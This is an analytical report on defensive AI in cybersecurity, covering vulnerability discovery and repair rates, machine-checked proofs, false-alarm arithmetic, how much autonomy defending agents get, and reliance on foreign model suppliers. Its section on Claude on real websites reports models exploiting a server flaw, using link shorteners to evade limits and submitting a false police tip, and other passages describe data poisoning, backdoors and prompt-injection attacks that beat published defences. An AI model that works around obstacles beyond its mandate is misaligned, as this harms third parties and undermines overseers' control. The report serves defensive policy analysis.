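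Attackers use only about 1.4 per cent of recorded vulnerabilities, and Clubic reports that this share is stable. Even so, if the number of recorded vulnerabilities doubles, defenders have to prepare for attacks on twice as many. VulnCheck added 1,363 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of exploited ones between January and mid-November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that it had added nearly 500 in the first half of the year. If both counts follow the same rules, the monthly average since June is more than double that of the first half.

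Repairs have not kept up with discovery. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that on 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent of the reported flaws therefore had a recorded fix.

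The ledger makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger listed 202 fixes in September, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. The ledger also leaves out the partners' repairs to their own products, so 4 per cent is not the repair rate of Project Glasswing as a whole. Many of the reports are recent, but the ledger already had about 2,100 unfixed reports in September and gained only 15 fixes in the following two months.

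A model can report a flaw within hours, but a maintainer then has to reproduce it, check whether someone has already reported it, judge how serious it is, write a patch and test it. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the 34 that were published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were still awaiting a decision, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

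Anthropic's own test of an early version of its scanner had a much better result. Professional testers examined 97 findings in 48 projects, all of which the model had rated as serious. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for a report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). The curl reports came from a single project that people had already searched thoroughly, so they are not a fair sample either. Whether a mistake is a vulnerability depends on what the program is supposed to guarantee its users, and Anthropic admits that its reports can get this wrong. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while the maintainers, who know their program best, rated only 51.3 per cent as serious.

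Supporters of defensive AI answer that organisations repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the first 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported. Supporters also say that reports can be made easier to handle. Maintainers who sign up for Anthropic's free scanner receive instructions for reproducing each flaw and, where available, a proposed patch. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said that a working exploit lets an engineer verify a report right away.

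The free scanner also leaves maintainers to check its findings, because Anthropic sends them without human review. Anthropic says the service is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Many volunteer projects can't keep up with those reports. The Hacker News adds that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks, so someone still has to review them.

Organisations can also accept that they will not repair every flaw and choose better which to repair first. In June the American cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed deadlines for patches. It now wants organisations to start with flaws that attackers already exploit and machines reachable from the internet, rather than rely on a severity score alone. The accountancy office could follow this rule without generative AI by patching its login device before its meeting-room display.

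### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

A mathematical proof can show that software works for every input up to a given size, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company worked with the firm Theorem to have Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that other programs use, for instance to open an image. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the scale of the effort.

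The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into exact mathematical statements that a program will end normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate program, Rocq, checked it, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. If a flaw in the software made the statement false, Claude repaired the code and wrote a new proof for the repaired version.

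This work found flaws that years of testing had missed. One flaw in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer that mostly tries small inputs could easily miss it.

Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Nobody has to read all the proofs, and checking them takes only computing time, whereas checking a claimed vulnerability takes a maintainer's time. People still have to check that the statement being proved is the right one.

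The guarantees cover only 239 entry points, the places where a test program passes data to a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The programs do one thing at a time and run on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most office laptops use a different type of processor, for which the same source code compiles to different instructions, so the proofs do not automatically apply to them.

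A program that never crashes can still be insecure. The login device didn't crash when it let people in without a password, so a proof that it never crashes could be correct and still miss the flaw. To rule out that flaw, someone would have to write down the rule that nobody gets in without a valid password and have the model prove that the device follows it. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. Proofs are therefore most useful for rules that are easy to state and apply to many programs, such as never writing outside the assigned memory.

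### Why most flagged alerts can be false

The high share of correct findings in Project Glasswing is weak evidence of how well a model would sort alarms. A model can often prove that a vulnerability is real by running an exploit on a test copy, but a security operations centre can't rerun a login to check whether the user was an intruder.

Anthropic gives one example of detection, in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of 1.5 million dollars after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The model could compare information across email, telephone and payments, a task that suits generative AI. But one success doesn't show how many frauds the model missed or how many honest payments it delayed. A bank could find out by giving the model to half its analysts, assigning cases at random to analysts with and without it, and comparing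 their decisions with what investigators later established.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose a security operations centre receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks, and a model flags 95 per cent of the real attacks and 1 per cent of the harmless alerts. On average it flags 9.5 real attacks and about 100 harmless alerts, so about 9 per cent of the flagged alerts are real.

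The table compares this result with three variations. In the last row, a second check of every flagged alert keeps 95 per cent of the real attacks and 5 per cent of the false alarms.

| 10,000 invented alerts | Real attacks flagged | False alarms flagged | Flagged alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real attacks, 1% false alarms | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 10 real attacks, 0.1% false alarms | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
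| 1 real attack, 1% false alarms | 0.95 | 100.0 | 1% |
| 10 real attacks, 1% false alarms, second check | 9.0 | 5.0 | 64% |

The model in the first row is still useful. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, checking all 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, while checking only the 109 flagged ones would take about 18. But if nobody checks the rest, the team misses one real attack in twenty. A buyer can learn very little from a supplier's claim of 95 per cent detection without also knowing the false alarm rate and roughly how rare real attacks are.

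The share in the last column depends more on false alarms than on missed attacks. Raising detection from 95 to 100 per cent would barely change the 9 per cent, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 49 per cent. This suggests that generative AI could add most after an older system has sifted all the alerts, which takes little computing power. A language model can then check the calendar, helpdesk messages and logs for context on the hundred alerts that remain.

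The 64 per cent in the last row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag every login from a hotel, the second check removes fewer false alarms. It also misses an average of 0.5 real attacks among the 109 alerts, so a team that fears one catastrophic break-in may prefer to check them all by hand.

### Who gains

Large software makers gain most directly because they can fix the bugs they find. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, in its most important systems through Project Glasswing. A later release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

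More patches need not mean much more work for the organisations that install them. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update and more than a thousand in November, but a municipality can install a thousand fixes in one update. FIRST, an international association of security teams, predicted in June that software makers' work would roughly double while the patching load stayed steady for organisations that only use software. Its forecast of about 66,000 recorded vulnerabilities for the year has turned out far too low, so its workload prediction also deserves some caution.

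Small organisations gain much less from AI when no patch is coming. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a device that supermarkets use to control their refrigeration, and its decoy systems recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in a US government database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches in March, so its use of AI can't help a shopkeeper, who can still take the device off the internet and plan to replace it.

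Small organisations are also at a disadvantage in detection. An accountancy office may go years without a serious attack, so nearly everything a model flags there will be harmless, as in the third row of the table. A security company that monitors a thousand such offices has analysts to investigate the alerts and can use what it learns at one office to protect the others. Hiring that company makes more sense for the office than buying a model and having a bookkeeper assess its alerts.

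Sceptics doubt that finding more flaws helps defenders if nobody repairs them. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic withheld the details. Nick Reese of New York University warned that a collection of unrepaired flaws is a tempting target for states and criminals. More than 1,600 entries in Anthropic's ledger are duplicates. Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws while reports waited, and some of those people could be attackers.

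VulnCheck's data so far show little sign that AI-assisted discovery has made flaws more dangerous. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers found with AI, attackers had exploited 14 by the middle of 2026, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the usual rate. Garrity, a harsh critic of Project Glasswing, nevertheless concluded that frontier models were for now more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the software's makers do. However, this evidence covers only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds one with AI has every reason to keep it secret. About 23 per cent of the exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of the year showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they were published.

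## How much a defending AI may do alone, and how it can be attacked

An AI system that searches program code for flaws can make mistakes that affect only the people who check its reports. A system that responds to intruders changes a running network, so its mistakes take effect at once. AIVD and RDI therefore ask organisations to think carefully about an AI system's mandate, meaning where they use the system and what it "mag" (may) do there.

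The AIVD and RDI warn that the risk of unpredictable or unwanted behaviour grows with the AI's mandate, but they do not explain why. A model with more permissions can combine them in ways that nobody tried beforehand, and people have the chance to stop fewer of its mistakes, even though the model itself is no less predictable.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example of an organisation that uses an agent to install patches and grants it write access to nearly all files. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the agent had been able only to install patches, the same request would have left the logs intact.

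In another of the guidance's examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require a restart. Nobody has attacked the agent; it is following its instructions literally, and its mandate is broad enough to allow this.

### From advice to acting alone

At the lowest level of autonomy, the AI only advises. At the accountancy office, it might recommend restoring the file server from last night's backup. A person should decide whether to do so, because it would wipe out a day's work. At the next level, the AI acts after approval. It could prepare to lock a partner's account after a strange login, and lock it once an analyst agrees. At the highest level, it acts alone. For example, it might disconnect a laptop that has started encrypting files, then tell the analyst.

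The British National Cyber Security Centre uses much the same scale, as Heaton (2026) reports in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. It calls the levels human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. These labels are easy to confuse, because Heaton puts approval of each step under "on the loop", while ASD's ACSC and its partners discuss it under "human in the loop". A contract with a security company should therefore describe in ordinary words which actions the system may take before a person reviews them.

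Closing an alarm also counts as acting alone, although it changes nothing on the network. The municipality's security company let its system close alarms on its own, which was what the attacker needed.

One system can have a different level of autonomy for each action. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to classify actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone can reverse them. They want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Designers or operators, not the AI, should decide which actions need approval.

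### When to disconnect a machine without asking

Disconnecting a machine from the network, called isolation, keeps an intruder from moving to other machines, but it also stops whatever work the machine was doing. Whether an AI should isolate a machine without waiting for approval depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is a real attack. Let *C* be the loss from isolating the machine for a false alarm, and *L* the extra loss if the attack is real and the defender waits. The average loss is (1 − *p*) × *C* from acting at once and *p* × *L* from waiting. Acting at once has the smaller average loss when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is larger than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

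In an invented example, a wholesaler's order server runs day and night. Isolating it by mistake costs €20,000 in missed deliveries, while leaving an intruder alone until staff arrive in the morning costs €500,000. Isolating the server is cheaper on average when the chance that an alarm is real exceeds a threshold of 20,000/520,000, or about 3.8 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, waiting costs €50,000 on average and isolating costs €18,000. At 2 per cent, waiting costs €10,000 and isolating costs €19,600.

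With these figures, the wholesaler should isolate the server even when nine alarms in ten are false. Many managers would find that hard to accept, but leaving the server connected during a real attack would do far more harm than isolating it needlessly.

The rule still does not justify isolation for every unusual log entry, because few of them come from real attacks. CERT-EU notes that logs often contain hundreds of millions of entries, so even a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate can overwhelm analysts. The chance that any one alarm is real is usually far below the wholesaler's threshold, so the system has to gather more evidence before it acts.

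It also needs a trustworthy value for *p*, which a model's verdict of "probably malicious" does not provide. The wholesaler would have to count how often such verdicts were right in the past, and that count is useful only while the mix of alarms stays the same.

An attacker can deliberately change that mix. Suppose the wholesaler has had 100 alarms, of which 10 were real. Isolating the server every time would have cost €1.8 million, and waiting every time €5 million. An attacker then sends harmless traffic that resembles a break-in and causes 400 more alarms, so that 2 per cent of all alarms are real. Isolating every time would now cost €9.8 million, while waiting would still cost €5 million. The attacker needs 160 extra alarms to make the two policies equally expensive.

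The attacker then benefits either way. If the AI keeps isolating the server, the attacker stops the deliveries without breaking in. If the wholesaler tells the AI to wait, the attacker can hide a real intrusion among the false alarms.

The wholesaler can limit the damage by allowing only a few automatic isolations per night and requiring a person's approval for more. It can also rely on signs that are hard to fake from outside, such as a server that has begun encrypting its own files. A milder response would be to block only the server's outgoing connections to unknown addresses, so that orders still come in. If a false alarm then costs €2,000, the 400 extra alarms cost €800,000 instead of €8 million, but an intruder can do more than on an isolated server.

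### How attackers can turn a defending AI

Attackers can use false alarms to exploit an AI system that works as intended. AIVD and RDI also describe *adversarial attacks*, which make the AI system itself behave in an unwanted or harmful way. They consider these attacks very hard to detect.

An attacker can poison a malware scanner's training data by adding malware samples labelled as harmless, and the scanner may then learn to pass similar files. An intruder can also gradually mislead a system that continually learns what is normal on its network. If the intruder copies slightly more data each week, the system may learn to treat the copying as normal.

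An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data or by altering the finished model. A buyer's tests are unlikely to reveal it, because the buyer doesn't know which input triggers it. A scanner could catch every malware sample in a month's trial and still pass any file that contains a certain string.

Inversion attacks matter most for a security model trained on an organisation's own past incidents. The model may have memorised machine names or even passwords, and someone who can query it may recover some of them. The risk is much smaller if the organisation never trains the model on its own data.

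AIVD and RDI do not name prompt injection, although it is often the easiest attack because it requires no access to the training data or the model. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it has to examine as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell them apart. CERT-EU wrote in 2025 that attackers were already hiding instructions in web pages, documents and emails, and that there was no obvious permanent fix.

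A defending AI is especially exposed to attack because it has to read what attackers write. An organisation can keep a writing assistant away from strangers' documents, but a malware scanner has to examine files that may be malicious. Even a login record can contain an attacker's words, because anyone trying to log in chooses what to type as the username. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

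A defending agent also tends to have more power than a writing assistant, so an attacker gains more by taking control of it. Security specialists call a trusted program a *confused deputy* when someone with few rights gets it to do something that person is not allowed to do directly. The action then appears in the logs as the trusted agent's, so it looks legitimate and takes longer to discover.

### How well the protections hold

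Researchers agree more about prompt injection than about most subjects in AI security. Protections against it that do well on a fixed list of attacks do much worse against an attacker who sees what fails and tries something else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two protections that rely on how the model's instructions are worded. "Spotlighting" marks which text the model can trust, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. An automated attack that adapted to the protection succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against each. Human testers found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises that research as finding success rates above 90 per cent against twelve published defences, and cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past each of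 the eight defences tested more than half the time.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack against each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier who tested its product and whether the testers could keep changing their attack.

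Both models are far weaker than the frontier models of 2026, but stronger models still have the same problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret placed in their instructions. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, while Claude took longer.

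The same researchers tested nine defensive set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

This is encouraging for a chatbot that must not reveal a password. It helps less with a malware scanner, where the harmful answer may be "this file is safe". A filter can search the output for a password, but it would have to examine the file itself to check that verdict.

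For agents, the equivalent of such a filter is a separate program that checks every action before the agent carries it out. If the agent reads an instruction to turn off the firewall and tries to follow it, the program blocks the action because it is not on its list of permitted actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing these programs with attackers who know the rules and adapt to them. In June 2026, when the paper proposed this test, nobody knew whether the programs would withstand such attacks better than earlier defences had. The test also counts how often a system asks a person for approval, because an analyst who receives a hundred requests a night will soon stop reading them carefully.

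Even a perfect check on the AI's actions does not stop an attacker from persuading it to do nothing. One remedy, as with the municipality's alarms, is to let only a person close an alarm. The AI can then raise suspicion but not remove it, so a hidden sentence that calls a flagged file harmless has very little effect.

### What the authorities advise

CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, published the five countries' guidance on 1 May 2026, and it is stricter about the mandate than anything AIVD and RDI wrote. Under this guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They should increase an agent's freedom in stages and reduce it after failures. Where possible, they should also consider whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping the task.

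Taken literally, the advice on low-risk tasks rules out much of what AIVD and RDI hope defensive AI will do. Isolating the wholesaler's order server is not low-risk, and neither is reading a bank's security logs. An organisation could still let an agent sort reports or draft searches, with a person reviewing its output before it reaches the network.

The guidance and the isolation rule also conflict in doubtful cases. ASD's ACSC and its partners want an agent to stop and call a person when it is uncertain. By the wholesaler's calculation, acting is better even at a 4 per cent chance of attack, when the agent is very uncertain. The two can be reconciled if the operators work out the threshold beforehand and put it into a fixed rule, so that the agent does not have to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

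In August 2026 the British NCSC issued its own interim guidance, which urges sandboxing (running a program in a closed-off environment), oversight and tight access controls, according to Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Heaton adds that organisations should not rely on a model's built-in safety features, advice that fits the test results. They should also give each agent its own identity and have a way to switch it off. The agency wrote the guidance after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised.

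### Claude on real websites

The clearest recent evidence on mandates comes from incidents with no attacker. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described how Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web tool. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal.

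Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of the behaviour as persistence. When Claude could not finish a task in the intended way, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. For example, when a university's public analysis tool gave an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to complete the calculation. While doing ordinary work, several models also used link-shortening services to evade a length limit that Anthropic had introduced partly to prevent injection attacks.

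In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

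Anthropic describes selected cases without saying how many tasks went normally, so its account does not show how often such things happen. The cases do show why a list of prohibitions is a poor way to define a mandate, since nobody can list everything an agent might try. A list of permitted actions, enforced by software outside the model, would have stopped the false tip even though nobody had foreseen it. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it moved some tests offline and heavily restricted what its models can do with the web tool, as Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports.

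The same habit could be dangerous in a security operations centre. An agent told to restore a crashed service might find that a firewall rule is blocking it and remove the rule.

### The cost of waiting for approval

Requiring approval can also make the response too slow. If attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, and an agent can cross a network even faster, an intruder may finish before an analyst has read the request.

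The isolation rule can include this cost. Suppose an intruder on the wholesaler's network does €1,000 of damage per minute, up to €500,000, and a false alarm still costs €20,000. The table shows how likely an attack must be before the AI should act without waiting. The last column assumes an attacker who works ten times as fast.

| Time until a person responds | Threshold at €1,000 of damage per minute | Threshold at €10,000 per minute |
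|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80% | 29% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 3.8% |
| 500 minutes, until morning | 3.8% | 3.8% |

If an analyst responds within five minutes, the wholesaler can leave most decisions about the slower attacker to the analyst. Against the faster attacker, a response after an hour is no better than one the next morning. The case for letting a system act alone is therefore strongest at night and in small organisations, which are also least able to supervise it.

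An organisation can reduce the harm from both mistakes by having the system disconnect the server at once, call the analyst on duty, and reconnect the server as soon as the analyst finds an innocent explanation. This works because disconnecting a server is easy to undo, so it would make no sense for deleting files.

A defensive system can act alone without using generative AI. A fixed rule can disconnect a server in a second, and hidden instructions cannot stop it from doing so. Injected text is a danger only in cases that need a model's judgement.

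The British NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders can do much with AI but cannot use it in the same way as attackers. One difference is that an attacker's agent can crash one company's server and try another company, whereas a defender's agent that crashes a server harms the organisation it is meant to protect.

On 24 November 2026 the agency advised organisations on attack programs such as ARTEX, which use a group of agents to search for weaknesses automatically. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the agency expects AI and agents to eventually become the best defence against these programs. It also says that such defences need time to mature and that basic security should come first. The attack programs mostly look for easy openings, such as default passwords and badly configured systems,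 which organisations can fix without AI.

The agency also recommends that organisations place tripwires, such as a false password or a decoy file, where no legitimate user would go. These are particularly well suited to automatic isolation. If a machine inside the wholesaler's network opens the decoy file, the chance of a real intrusion is far above 3.8 per cent, and an outsider cannot set off the alarm without first getting in. The wholesaler could therefore safely let a simple program disconnect that machine at three in the morning.

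## Dependence on foreign AI suppliers

AIVD and RDI's second reservation about defensive AI is that Dutch defence will depend on foreign suppliers if it needs generative AI and most of the best models come from outside Europe. A wholesaler that uses generative AI will usually rent it from a foreign company, which could switch it off. No foreign company can switch off a wholesaler's own fixed rule for disconnecting a server. The two bodies mention privacy, sensitive data, legal compliance and the difficulty of leaving a supplier, but their only advice is to be aware of these risks.

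### What can go wrong

The data that a security team gives a model would also help an attacker. The accountancy office's security company might send a hosted model usernames, machine names and a note about an unpatched device when asking about a strange login. A thief could steal this data from the supplier, or a foreign government could demand it. The company can replace each name with a code before sending the records. If it always uses the same code for the same name, the model can still connect related records.

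Lock-in means that a customer has great difficulty switching suppliers. *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* (Van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026), a TNO study of language models for government, attributes it to high switching costs and products that do not work together. A security team can replace a model fairly easily if it owns the instructions it gives the model and the connections to its log software, but it has to rebuild them if they are part of one supplier's product.

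A supplier can also change a model without the customer's consent. In the Dutch government's answers to parliament of 1 June 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd*, Van Weel and Aerdts (2026) warned that updates can alter a model's results in ways the customer does not control. In the security operations centre with 10,000 alerts, about half of the flagged alerts were real at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If an update raised that rate to 0.5 per cent, only 16 per cent would be real, and a rule for isolating servers based on the old figure would be wrong. The team can detect such a change by testing every new version on the same set of old alerts.

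Finally, a supplier can withdraw access altogether, or its government can force it to. AIVD and RDI did not mention this risk, which may have seemed remote in September 2024.

### What the AI Act requires of suppliers

The AIVD and RDI wrote that most leading models come from countries where the European AI Act will not apply. This is misleading, because the act covers any supplier that offers a model in the European Union, wherever the supplier is based.

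The AIVD and RDI also cited Stanford University for the finding that compliance with the EU AI Act was still insufficient. They almost certainly meant a June 2023 study that graded ten suppliers on twelve requirements in the European Parliament's draft. The study is very weak evidence about compliance in 2026, because the act was not yet law at the time, its final requirements are different, and suppliers have since replaced the models in the study.

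The duties for general-purpose models, which include large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025. Suppliers must document a model's purpose, training methods and data. For the most powerful models, which the act classes as posing a "systemic risk", they must also assess those risks, look for vulnerabilities and track serious incidents. The European Commission supervises compliance. Under the act's timetable, it can enforce the duties with fines from 2 August 2026, though suppliers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

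A Dutch buyer can therefore expect better documentation than in 2024. But the duties do not require a supplier to keep a model available or unchanged, so even full compliance would remove only some of the risks of dependence. Van Weel and Aerdts thought it was too early to judge how well the duties work, or to add more.

### The cabinet's answers on Claude Mythos

Members of parliament El Boujdaini and Kathmann had sent their questions on 24 April, after the newspaper NRC reported that unauthorised people might have gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. They asked whether governments should get access to Mythos to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers used them.

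The cabinet urged restraint in seeking operational access to a non-European supplier's model for this purpose. It cited independent research showing that detecting vulnerabilities effectively often does not require a frontier model, and said the gap with lesser models might be smaller than the publicity suggested. It also argued that accepting the suppliers' offer could increase dependence on them, because they decide who gets access and on what terms. Organisations, it said, can arrange AI detection safely and responsibly if they do not tie it to one supplier. Van Weel and Aerdts did not rule out access, saying the need for it depends on the circumstances.

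The first reason matters most, because being able to switch between several less capable models is little use if they all miss an important flaw.

In the other answers, Van Weel and Aerdts stressed that Mythos was not the only source of risk, since open models were approaching the same abilities. They described AI as useful to both attackers and defenders. They relied on privacy law, the coming Cybersecurity Act and the government's existing security standard to protect government systems, with RDI as supervisor. They held organisations primarily responsible for their own resilience, with the NCSC coordinating the response to cross-border incidents. They responded to parliament's wish for an independent AI council by pointing to a study of a possible AI safety institute. When asked whether the government knew enough about the theft and leaking of models, they described suppliers' duties under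 the AI Act but did not answer yes or no.

They also argued that a model's abilities come largely from the "harness", the software around it that gives it tools and organises its work. Their evidence was leaked source code from Anthropic's Claude Code. Source code can show that a harness is elaborate, but measuring how much it contributes would require running different models in the same harness.

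### Testing the first reason

Van Weel and Aerdts did not name the independent research. The most likely candidate is *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an April 2026 study by Fort for the security company AISLE. Its findings were known in the Netherlands, since the news site NL Times covered them in an article that also quoted the head of the NCSC.

AISLE took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker write more data into a section of memory than it can hold. Only one fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

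Fort later gave six of the models the FreeBSD code from before and after its repair, three times each. All six found the flaw every time in the old code, but five also reported a vulnerability at least once in the repaired code. Such a model would exhaust a maintainer with a long list of reports.

The study also made the search much easier than it is in practice, as Fort acknowledges. Someone had already found the right piece of code, and the question about OpenBSD hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. According to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the security company Semgrep gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the complete files and told them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed out the right function.

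AISLE in effect replied with a better harness, a simple tool described in *System Over Model* that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look. The tool repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with a very small model, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. But AISLE did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw this way. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports a researcher's similar results with commercial models.

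Running a cheap model many times can make up for some of its weakness. If it detects a flaw in 10 per cent of runs, 20 independent runs have about an 88 per cent chance of finding it. If it never detects the flaw, more runs only add false reports.

Other tests show a larger gap. The security company XBOW judged Mythos substantially better than earlier models at finding possible vulnerabilities, especially with access to the source code. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos gained full control with 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 with one or two. The ExploitBench result matters less to defenders, who can often repair a flaw without building a complete attack. Both testers noted that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper, and XBOW thought it was probably the better choice for most uses.

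AISLE has a commercial interest in the debate because it sells a system that competes with Anthropic's and works with any model. It profits if buyers believe the choice of model matters little. According to the essay, Bruce Schneier, a prominent critic of Project Glasswing, advises AISLE.

The cabinet's first reason therefore holds for many ordinary flaws, and for an organisation that has never searched its code with any model. It is much weaker for subtle flaws in software that people have already searched thoroughly, such as operating systems and browsers. A municipality that only uses such software depends more on the maker having a frontier model than on a Dutch public body having one.

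### Access withdrawn, and partly granted

On 12 June, eleven days after the cabinet's answers, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, but its other models stayed available.

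More than a hundred security chiefs, researchers and technology leaders asked the US government to reverse its export ban on Anthropic's models, according to Visterin (2026) in *Securitywereld vraagt VS om exportverbod op Anthropic-modellen terug te draaien*. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July after 19 days, with new safeguards and changes to access, according to McCann (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. Foreign institutions still did not know whether they would get access to Mythos.

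The Dutch cabinet had received no warning that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models would be switched off worldwide. In a second set of answers to parliamentary questions, dated 31 August, the state secretary expected limited consequences for Dutch business because enough good alternatives remained (Aerdts, 2026, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*). Aerdts repeated the call for restraint and again cited the research, but added that companies without frontier models could in time become less able to find and repair vulnerabilities, and that the Netherlands should work with European partners to secure access.

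These positions are compatible if the Netherlands wants to be able to get access without relying on one supplier for its security. Even so, an agency that first asks for access in an emergency may wait months for it.

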